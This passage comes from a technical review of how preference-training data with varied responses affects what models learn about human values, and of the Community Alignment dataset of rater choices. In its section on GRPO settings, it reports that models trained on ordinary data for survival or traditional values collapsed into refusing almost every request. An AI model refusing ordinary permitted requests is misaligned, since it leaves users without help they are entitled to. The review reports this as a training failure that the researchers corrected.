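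The researchers' claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary datasets is too strong. Fine-tuning on the 21-model data gave win rates of 60–65% for survival values, all at least ten standard errors above chance.

The standard errors also show that a win rate near 50% usually means the judge saw no difference, rather than that each model won half the time. Assume each of the 608 test prompts provides one comparison and a tie counts as half a win. If *w* is the win rate and *s* its standard error, then

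wins − losses = 2w − 1

wins + losses = 4 × 608 × s² + (2w − 1)²

with wins and losses as shares of all prompts. For the 8B model that DPO trained towards traditional values, these equations give approximately:

| Training data | More traditional than the original | Tie | Less traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, temperature 1 | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| 21 models | 13% | 86% | under 1% |
| NC sampling | 63% | 37% | under 1% |

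The 21-model data moved the model in the right direction, but only on about one prompt in eight.

### Comparing models trained for opposite values

A win rate for one value can rise for reasons unrelated to the rater's choices. Prompt steering with one-model data gave the 8B model a win rate of 60.9% when the target was self-expression, but only 40.1% when the target was survival values. The example responses therefore moved the model towards self-expression by almost the same amount whichever ones the judge had chosen.

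Adding the win rates for two opposite values cancels this shared shift. If a dataset taught the model nothing about the rater, the models trained for either value would be equivalent and their win rates would add up to about 100%. Any excess shows how far the rater's choices pulled the two models apart. This assumes that the judge treats the two poles as mirror images, which is reasonable because its instructions ask the same question for both. For the 8B model, the excess in percentage points is:

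| Opposite values | Method | One model, temperature 1 | 21 models | NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and secular-rational | Prompt steering | −0.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| | SFT | 0.8 | 6.2 | 26.6 |
| | DPO | 1.7 | 9.0 | 51.3 |
| | GRPO | 3.1 | 8.2 | 47.1 |
| Survival and self-expression | Prompt steering | 1.0 | 3.9 | 19.8 |
| | SFT | 3.7 | 13.7 | 51.0 |
| | DPO | 18.5 | 24.8 | 76.6 |
| | GRPO | 6.2 | 18.8 | 67.3 |

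The 70B model shows a similar pattern. Across both models and all three fine-tuning methods, the smallest excess from NC data (26.1) is larger than the largest from either of the other datasets (24.8). With fine-tuning, the 21-model data separated the opposite raters a tenth to a third as much as the NC data did.

This comparison also helps explain the one case where NC sampling did worse. Both sets of NC examples moved the 8B model towards self-expression, but the examples chosen for self-expression moved it much further. The NC data therefore separated the two raters by 19.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the 21-model data, even though it failed to steer the model towards survival values.

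### Differences besides variety

The GRPO comparisons do not all use the same β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the researchers trained models on either ordinary dataset for survival or traditional values, the models tended to collapse into refusing requests. With a low penalty, models trained on PRISM's short responses answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers raised the penalty to prevent this. For the 8B model and survival values, β was 0.4 with both ordinary datasets but 0.1 with NC data, so the NC-trained model could move further from its starting point.

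The penalty cannot explain the whole advantage, because some comparisons used the same penalty setting. For the 8B model and traditional values, the win rate was 51.2% with the one-model data and 82.7% with the NC data, both at β = 0.1. For the 70B model and self-expression, β was 0.4 with all three datasets, and NC data still beat the 21-model data by 13.6 points. The corresponding lead for secular-rational values was only 4.6 points.

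Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty, and it produced most of the gap in at least one of the cases with unequal settings. For the 8B model and survival values, NC data led the 21-model data by 12.5 points after SFT and 14.6 points after GRPO.

Different length limits make it harder to compare the other results with those from the 21-model data. When testing models trained on that data, the researchers gave both the adapted and the original model PRISM's system prompt and a limit of 256 tokens. In the other tests, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens. Shorter answers leave less room to express a value, which may have produced more ties. The evidence that NC sampling from one model beats a mixture of models is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats independent sampling from the same model.

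The researchers also did not vary the amount of data, so the experiment shows only how much the methods learned from about 5,000 prompts. A much larger set of ordinary candidates might have taught the models more, because in the choice model many faint differences can add up to a clear signal.

### What the trained models wrote

The published examples suggest that NC training changed the form of the answers as well as their values. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, models trained on one-model data mostly wrote long overviews of the arguments on both sides. NC-trained models usually wrote a single paragraph from one point of view, which they often named at the start.

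This format probably makes it easier for the judge to assign a value to an answer, but it can't explain why the same candidate sets moved models in opposite directions. After GRPO on NC data, the 8B model trained for traditional values began its answer "From a spiritual and philosophical perspective" and wrote about respect for the natural order. The one trained for secular-rational values began "From a scientific perspective" and discussed nutrition and farming practices.

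Some answers expressed the target value less clearly. After DPO on NC data, an answer from the 8B model trained for traditional values began "As a budget-conscious consumer" and described how the model shops for its family. Family may count as traditional, but the emphasis on affordability fits survival values better. A user who wanted traditional advice might also find it odd for a chatbot to claim to have a family.

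The win rates also do not measure whether the answers were helpful. With β at its usual DPO setting of 0.05, the 70B model trained for self-expression sometimes ended its answers by counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself. The researchers fixed this by raising β to 0.2.

### The judge as a stand-in for human raters

The judge's choices are easier to learn from than a human rater's. The judge applies one value consistently across thousands of candidate sets, while a human rater makes far fewer comparisons and may choose a response for its warmth, accuracy or length. If a method learns little about values from the judge's choices among similar responses, it will probably learn even less from a person's.

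The same reasoning does not support the positive result, because real raters may care too little about these values for varied candidates to separate one rater from another as clearly. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated value alignment at only 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely. A traditional rater might well choose a secular answer because it was more accurate.

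The judge also makes mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these do not undermine their main conclusion, because the same judge labels the data and evaluates the models. The experiment therefore measures whether training can recover that judge's preferences, right or wrong. This is a good defence of the claim that candidate variety affects learning, but it offers less assurance that the trained models express traditional values as people understand them, since a model could score well by learning the judge's mistakes.

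### Other studies of differences between responses

*Value Drifts* (2025) provides independent evidence that ordinary preference data contain little contrast in values. It estimated the stances of preferred and rejected responses in Anthropic's HH dataset and UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from several models, and found only minor differences. Most pairs differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, which the study suggests is why preference training did little to change the values models had acquired during SFT.

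Other researchers have found that larger differences help preference training in general. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt can produce only a small DPO update if preferences between its responses vary little. In one experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

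*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares 21 preference datasets with different gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. The size of the gap strongly predicted how much a model improved, but any gap above a certain minimum was enough for the best results. Quality is easier to study than values because standard tests can show whether a model has improved.

Two different models can still produce a pair of similar responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which studies reasoning tasks, separates the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality between two of their responses. The gap in quality can vary greatly across pairs from the same two models. Something similar may be true of values, which would help explain why 21 models produced so many similar candidate sets.

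*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains the benefit of contrast differently. It finds that DPO's results depend mostly on the quality of the chosen responses, and that contrast helps mainly by improving those responses. Likewise, the response the judge chooses from varied candidates should express the target value more strongly than the one it chooses from similar candidates.

Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. For the 8B model, SFT on only the chosen responses in the NC data produced about half of DPO's separation between traditional and secular-rational raters and two-thirds of its separation on the other dimension. The rest may come from the rejected responses, DPO's additional training, or both.

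None of these studies repeats the comparison of the three datasets or trains models on choices people made from candidate sets with more and with less variety in values.

### A possible feedback loop

Similar candidates could help keep later candidates similar. If a developer trains a model on choices among similar responses and the model's values barely change, the candidates it writes for the next round are similar too. The next group of raters then has no better chance than the first of showing where they disagree.

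The experiment best supports the first step on the traditional/secular-rational dimension, where fine-tuning on data from one model mostly separated the opposite raters by less than four points. On the other dimension, DPO separated them by 17 to 19 points, so repeated rounds might gradually widen the range of values a developer could learn about.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that earlier models often write the candidate responses for later ones or judge the training examples. But Zhang and colleagues ran only one round of training and did not measure the value coverage of new candidate sets from the trained models. The claim that those sets would remain similar is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for a model whose answers tie with the original's on 94% of prompts.

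The loop would be worse if each round also made the responses less varied. *DIVE* (2025) argues that the loss of variety from preference training accumulates when a model repeatedly trains on its own output. To counter this, it samples more responses per question, reuses responses from all earlier rounds, and selects varied examples for training.

However, repeated training does not always strengthen a model's existing tendencies. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* found that, in one fine-tuning setup, traits rarely grew stronger from round to round. In the examples it shows, traits grew stronger only with a sample size of 30, and with larger samples they stayed stable or faded. The paper still describes repeated preference training as a plausible way for a trait to intensify, because users may favour qualities such as warmth or flattery in each round.

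Raters' preferences could also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system in which people's choices shape the next model and the model's output shapes what people want. In this theory, the long-run outcome depends on whether training continues to include reference data. If people came to prefer the responses they saw most often, some of the agreement in later datasets would be genuine but partly caused by the models.

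NC sampling can interrupt the loop without a change of model, since the same Llama model wrote the responses in the first and third datasets. But a developer would have to keep using it. A model trained for traditional values would probably give traditional answers by default, so if the developer went back to drawing its responses independently, secular raters might find none they wanted to choose.

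## The Community Alignment dataset and its later uses

The training experiments used a model judge instead of human raters. Community Alignment uses negatively-correlated (NC) sampling with human raters, so researchers can check whether people's choices reflect their values when the responses vary. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English, from 3,603 raters in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. In each comparison, the rater chose one of four responses, which gives three pairs for training, or about 700,000 across the dataset.

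### What the raters did

A data-labelling company recruited the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The raters worked in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. The researchers used the second wave to add people from groups that the first had under-represented. The dataset's first release, in July 2025, contained almost 200,000 comparisons.

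Raters began with prompts that the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and the rater wrote every message after the opening one. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the responses. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Only the opening turn included a default response alongside the NC responses, so roughly four in ten comparisons had a default option.

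For the prepared prompts, the researchers used the same Llama model to generate requests about everyday uses of a chatbot, such as editing a text, planning a trip, getting career advice or asking the chatbot about its personality. They favoured the kinds of use that had divided people most in an earlier survey they ran in the same five countries. This produced 1,146 English prompts, which professional translators put into the other languages.

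Every rater first completed ten practice conversations. Some of these were attention tests, in which a request for a school science essay might be followed by one essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a cruise. The researchers dropped anyone who failed two or more tests, and removed over 350 people in total for failing quality or performance checks.

### Ten or more raters on one prompt

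In PRISM and HH, only one person judged each prompt, so two raters' choices may differ because they saw different prompts. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This number of prompts is larger than the number of English originals, so it presumably includes each translation as a separate prompt.

Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several raters judge the same prompts, apart from DICES, which covers only safety. However, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues that differences between raters are information and should not be treated as errors, notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset originally gave only the average score from five raters but now includes their individual ratings. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each pair of answers. Community Alignment's advantage is that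 it combines shared prompts with a long record of each rater's other choices.

Votes on shared prompts provide the frequencies that distributional pluralism requires and allow researchers to test voting rules on real preferences. But ten votes per prompt are few. Suppose ten raters see four replies to a request for help with a wedding speech, and their votes split 4–3–2–1. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 10 (22%) chose the same reply. If everyone had picked at random, we would expect 25%. The split therefore gives no sign that any reply was better or that the raters had preferences at all.

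A clear majority is only slightly more informative. If ten people choose at random among four replies, one reply gets six or more votes about 8% of the time. Across 2,582 prompts with ten raters each, chance alone would produce about 200 such majorities. Anyone looking for striking examples would find many, so the vote on a single prompt is weak evidence.

Averaging over all the shared prompts solves this problem. The average rate of agreement would be accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, enough to show whether raters share any preferences at all. But it would not show whether raters split into opposing groups or split by chance. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether raters who side together on one prompt also do so on others.

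Dividing the raters of one prompt into groups makes the estimates even less certain. With ten raters, the standard error for a reply that half the population prefers is about 16 percentage points. With five religious and five secular raters, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 32 points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that estimates for finer subgroups are less precise, but they also show the risk of looking only at the total. In their example, one group prefers option A 80% of the time and an equally large group prefers it 20% of the time. A model that reversed the two groups' preferences would match the overall vote but be wrong about both groups.

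The choice of topics limits what can be learned from the shared prompts. When the researchers asked Llama for prompts, they ruled out politics, physical health, mental and emotional health, human rights and several other subjects. They would probably have excluded "I'm struggling with a loss" as a matter of emotional health. The instructions encouraged raters to raise religion or politics in their own prompts, but usually only one person chose among the responses to each of those. The prompts with the most raters are therefore about everyday topics rather than the topics most likely to divide people by their values.

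### One rater's choices across many prompts

An analyst can separate stable preferences from chance by randomly splitting each rater's choices in half and checking whether one half predicts the other.

Suppose raters from the two hypothetical groups in the choice model, with weights of +2 and −2 on religious content, each make 60 choices. An analyst splits each rater's choices in half and counts how often the rater picks the more religious response in each half. When the responses differ by 1 on this feature, the correlation between the two counts across raters is about 0.98. When they differ by 0.1, it is about 0.23, even though the raters' values are the same. A low correlation in real data could therefore mean that raters have weak preferences or that the responses were too similar.

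The test works best when everyone judges the same prompts, but most of the choices in Community Alignment may come from prompts that raters wrote themselves. Ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts works out to an average of only about seven choices per rater on shared prompts, although the true number may be higher. On their own prompts, raters choose from sets of responses that nobody else saw. Someone who asks about scripture and someone who asks about spreadsheets will produce different records even if they would have made the same choices on the same prompts. An analyst has to account for the topic before attributing the difference to values.

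Chance also plays a part in individual choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the two scores were 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the search excluded differences under 15 points. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to show the same people a random selection of candidate sets twice.

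### Written reasons and the default response

Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, and these explanations can help researchers spot caricatures. If several religious raters write that they chose the secular reply because it was kinder or less preachy, that is evidence that they disliked the tone of the spiritual one.

All raters had to write their explanations in English, even if they had read the responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so that managers could check the quality. The researchers also removed raters who repeatedly gave poor explanations. This probably left more careful raters, but it may also have excluded people who had clear preferences and found them hard to explain in a second language.

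Because each opening turn includes the model's default response, the dataset can also be used to measure how often people prefer that response. If raters had no preference among the four responses, they would choose the default 25% of the time. A higher share would suggest that many people are content with the default. If some raters chose it far more often than others across many prompts, that would be a systematic difference between people.

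Length could distort this comparison, because the instruction for default responses asked for short replies and the NC instruction did not mention length. The order of the responses could also distort it. Zhang and colleagues describe the default as the fourth response, and if raters always saw it last, a habit of choosing the first or last option would change how often they chose it. Analysts can adjust for length, but they can adjust for order only if the default's position varied.

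### Who the raters are

Zhang and colleagues wanted their raters to resemble the people who use generative AI in each country, a younger group than the general population. The full sample missed this target in several ways. In India, for example, 69% of the raters were men. They therefore selected balanced subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that match their targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within 5 percentage points, or 10 points for people aged 55 and over in France and Italy.

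The subsets do not match on education or politics. The last three columns below give figures for the balanced subsets, added up from the researchers' more detailed categories.

| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Completed post-secondary education | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 73% | 37% | 20% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 79% | 27% | 16% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 74% | 20% | 18% |
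| Italy | 531 | 290 | 71% | 24% | 10% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 77% | 34% | 15% |

Many of the remaining raters called themselves centrist, declined to answer or said they did not think of themselves in these terms. In the United States, balancing the sample by age, gender and ethnicity made the political imbalance slightly worse. Among all American raters, 33% leaned left and 17% leaned right.

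The balanced subset has about the right mix of ages and ethnic groups, but a vote count from it may still understate how many people want a traditional reply, because the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions correlate with political divides. Researchers can reweight the data by politics or education, but the weights become large when a group has few members. Only 9% of the balanced American subset, or about 33 people, had no education beyond secondary school.

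Participants needed some English, which made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the United States. Zhang and colleagues also found that many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. They caution against treating the balanced subsets as fully representative.

### Studies that use the data

Several later studies use only the English part of the dataset, which leaves out two-thirds of the comparisons. One is *MixDPO* (2026), which adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) to account for preference strength. It used PRISM, HH and the first release of Community Alignment, which had 3,196 raters before the restriction to English. *MixDPO* describes Community Alignment as targeting judgments grounded in established cultural value dimensions. That overstates the design, because the NC instruction specifies only "diverse values" and the prepared prompts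 mostly concern ordinary tasks.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and on about 137,000 pairs from some 770 English-language raters in Community Alignment. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping samples of the data, with each pair included in 20 samples and left out of five. If a model predicts a choice well only when that choice was in its training data, it has memorised the choice without learning a general rule that covers it.

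In PRISM, the strongest influence on the reward models was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models learned to favour some models' styles, then had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred a response from a less popular model. Community Alignment avoids this because one model, Llama, wrote all of its responses. However, the dataset therefore cannot show what people think of responses that Llama would never write.

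Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the pairs the models predicted well from those they predicted badly. In PRISM, pairs that were moderately hard to predict often included opinionated responses on controversial political topics, where the preferred response depends on the rater's own position. In Community Alignment, they found few such features, most often formatting and topic. They suggest that the differences between responses are subtler there because the responses all come from the same model.

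That is a reason to be cautious about how much variety NC sampling adds, but it is weak evidence that the responses share the same values. The method summarised the differences between responses with at most 32 features, based on a small language model's representation of the text, and could easily have missed differences in outlook. The shared prompts also exclude politics, the subject that stood out in PRISM. Each reward model gave a response a single score for all raters, so opposing preferences would appear as noise.

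The models were much worse at predicting new choices by raters with no more than a secondary education, almost all of whom joined in the second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this, and they treat it as an effect of recruitment. But these raters may also value different things or choose less consistently. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely.

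*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) has a design better suited to finding stable differences, because it gives each rater separate weights. In the notation of the choice model, it sets

θ_u = V w_u

where the columns of *V* are a few directions of preference that all raters share, and w_u contains rater *u*'s weight on each. With eight directions, for example, the method has to estimate only eight numbers per person, even if the representation of each response has thousands of dimensions. Researchers can then test whether a rater's own weights predict choices left out of the fitting better than the average rater's weights do. If they do, the rater has stable preferences that differ from the average. If they do not, the difference may be noise, or the shared directions may have missed it.

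The study applies this method to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Each choice produces three pairs, so a typical rater made about 75 independent decisions. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per rater, and according to the study, a failure to find differences there could simply reflect the small sample. The study also tests whether the method recovers known differences from a realistic amount of data. This test uses 60 artificial personas with 240 pairs each (14,400 in total), close to the median for the human raters.

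The study includes only raters with at least 50 usable pairs, which favours people who completed more conversations. This may affect the result, because such raters may be more consistent than average, or more tired by the end.

### Where other datasets get their responses

Most preference datasets use responses that models wrote independently, but some use human writing. Zhang and colleagues mention OpenAssistant, in which volunteers both wrote and judged the conversations, and two datasets built from Reddit and Stack Overflow posts. The variety in these sources depends on who uses the sites rather than on the variety a language model can produce.

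For *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) selected Reddit comments that contrast with one another. They gathered 12,149 posts from 6,919 communities and chose about four comments per post. They favoured comments that were relevant to the post but unlike those already chosen, and drew them from different levels of popularity and emotional tone. They rejected any comment with a similarity of 0.8 or more to one already chosen. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, repeated answers from a single model usually exceeded that level, though the two studies may not measure similarity on the same scale.

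For CommunityBench, Lin and Wei inferred the community's preferences among the four comments from votes rather than direct choices. This is difficult because Reddit publishes only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes. A comment with a score of 5 could have 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes (67% approval) or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes (51%). Lin and Wei estimated the missing counts from the post's overall share of upvotes.

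The resulting preferences are spread fairly widely, with an average entropy of 1.54 out of a maximum of 2 for four options, if the figure is in bits. But the selection procedure affects this figure because it includes comments with different levels of popularity. Comments posted early also have more time to collect votes, and people who vote on one comment may never read the others. The data don't record how each person voted, so they can show differences between communities but not stable differences between individuals.

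OpenAI's Collective Alignment dataset is closer in design to Community Alignment. HyperAI's catalogue page for it, *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, lists 1,078 artificial prompts with four candidate responses each, and 18,384 evaluations from 1,012 raters, an average of about 17 per prompt and 18 per rater. The dataset also includes the raters' reasons and demographic details.

It has somewhat more votes per prompt than the minimum of ten guaranteed for Community Alignment's shared prompts, which makes it useful for estimating how opinion divides on a given question. But each rater provides about a quarter as many judgments as the median rater in Community Alignment, so individual preferences are harder to estimate.

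### A direct test with human raters

Community Alignment cannot show how much more disagreement NC sampling reveals, because its raters never judged four default responses to the same prompts. Comparing it with PRISM would not show this either, because the two datasets have different raters, prompts and models. PRISM's participants also rated responses on a slider, while Community Alignment's picked a favourite.

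Researchers could look for a substitute within Community Alignment, but differences between prompts would confound the comparison. Some NC sets probably contain large differences in values and others very small ones, so an analyst could check whether individual raters choose more consistently when the responses differ more. However, a request for a packing list may produce four similar replies because there is little to disagree about, and raters might have had no stable preferences even among more varied replies. Opening and later turns are no easier to compare, because raters write their own follow-up messages.

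An experiment could avoid these problems by assigning the candidate sets at random. For each shared prompt, half the raters would see four independent responses and the other half would see four NC responses from the same model, with similar lengths and in random order. Each rater would judge many sets of both kinds, and some sets would appear twice to measure inconsistency. The researchers would then compare how well a rater's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others for each kind of set.

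If the limit matters in practice, raters' past choices should better predict their new ones when they see varied sets of responses, and people with different values should differ more in what they choose. If predictability hardly changed, the likely reason is that the NC responses did not differ in ways these raters cared about, or that the raters cared more about accuracy, warmth and length than about values.
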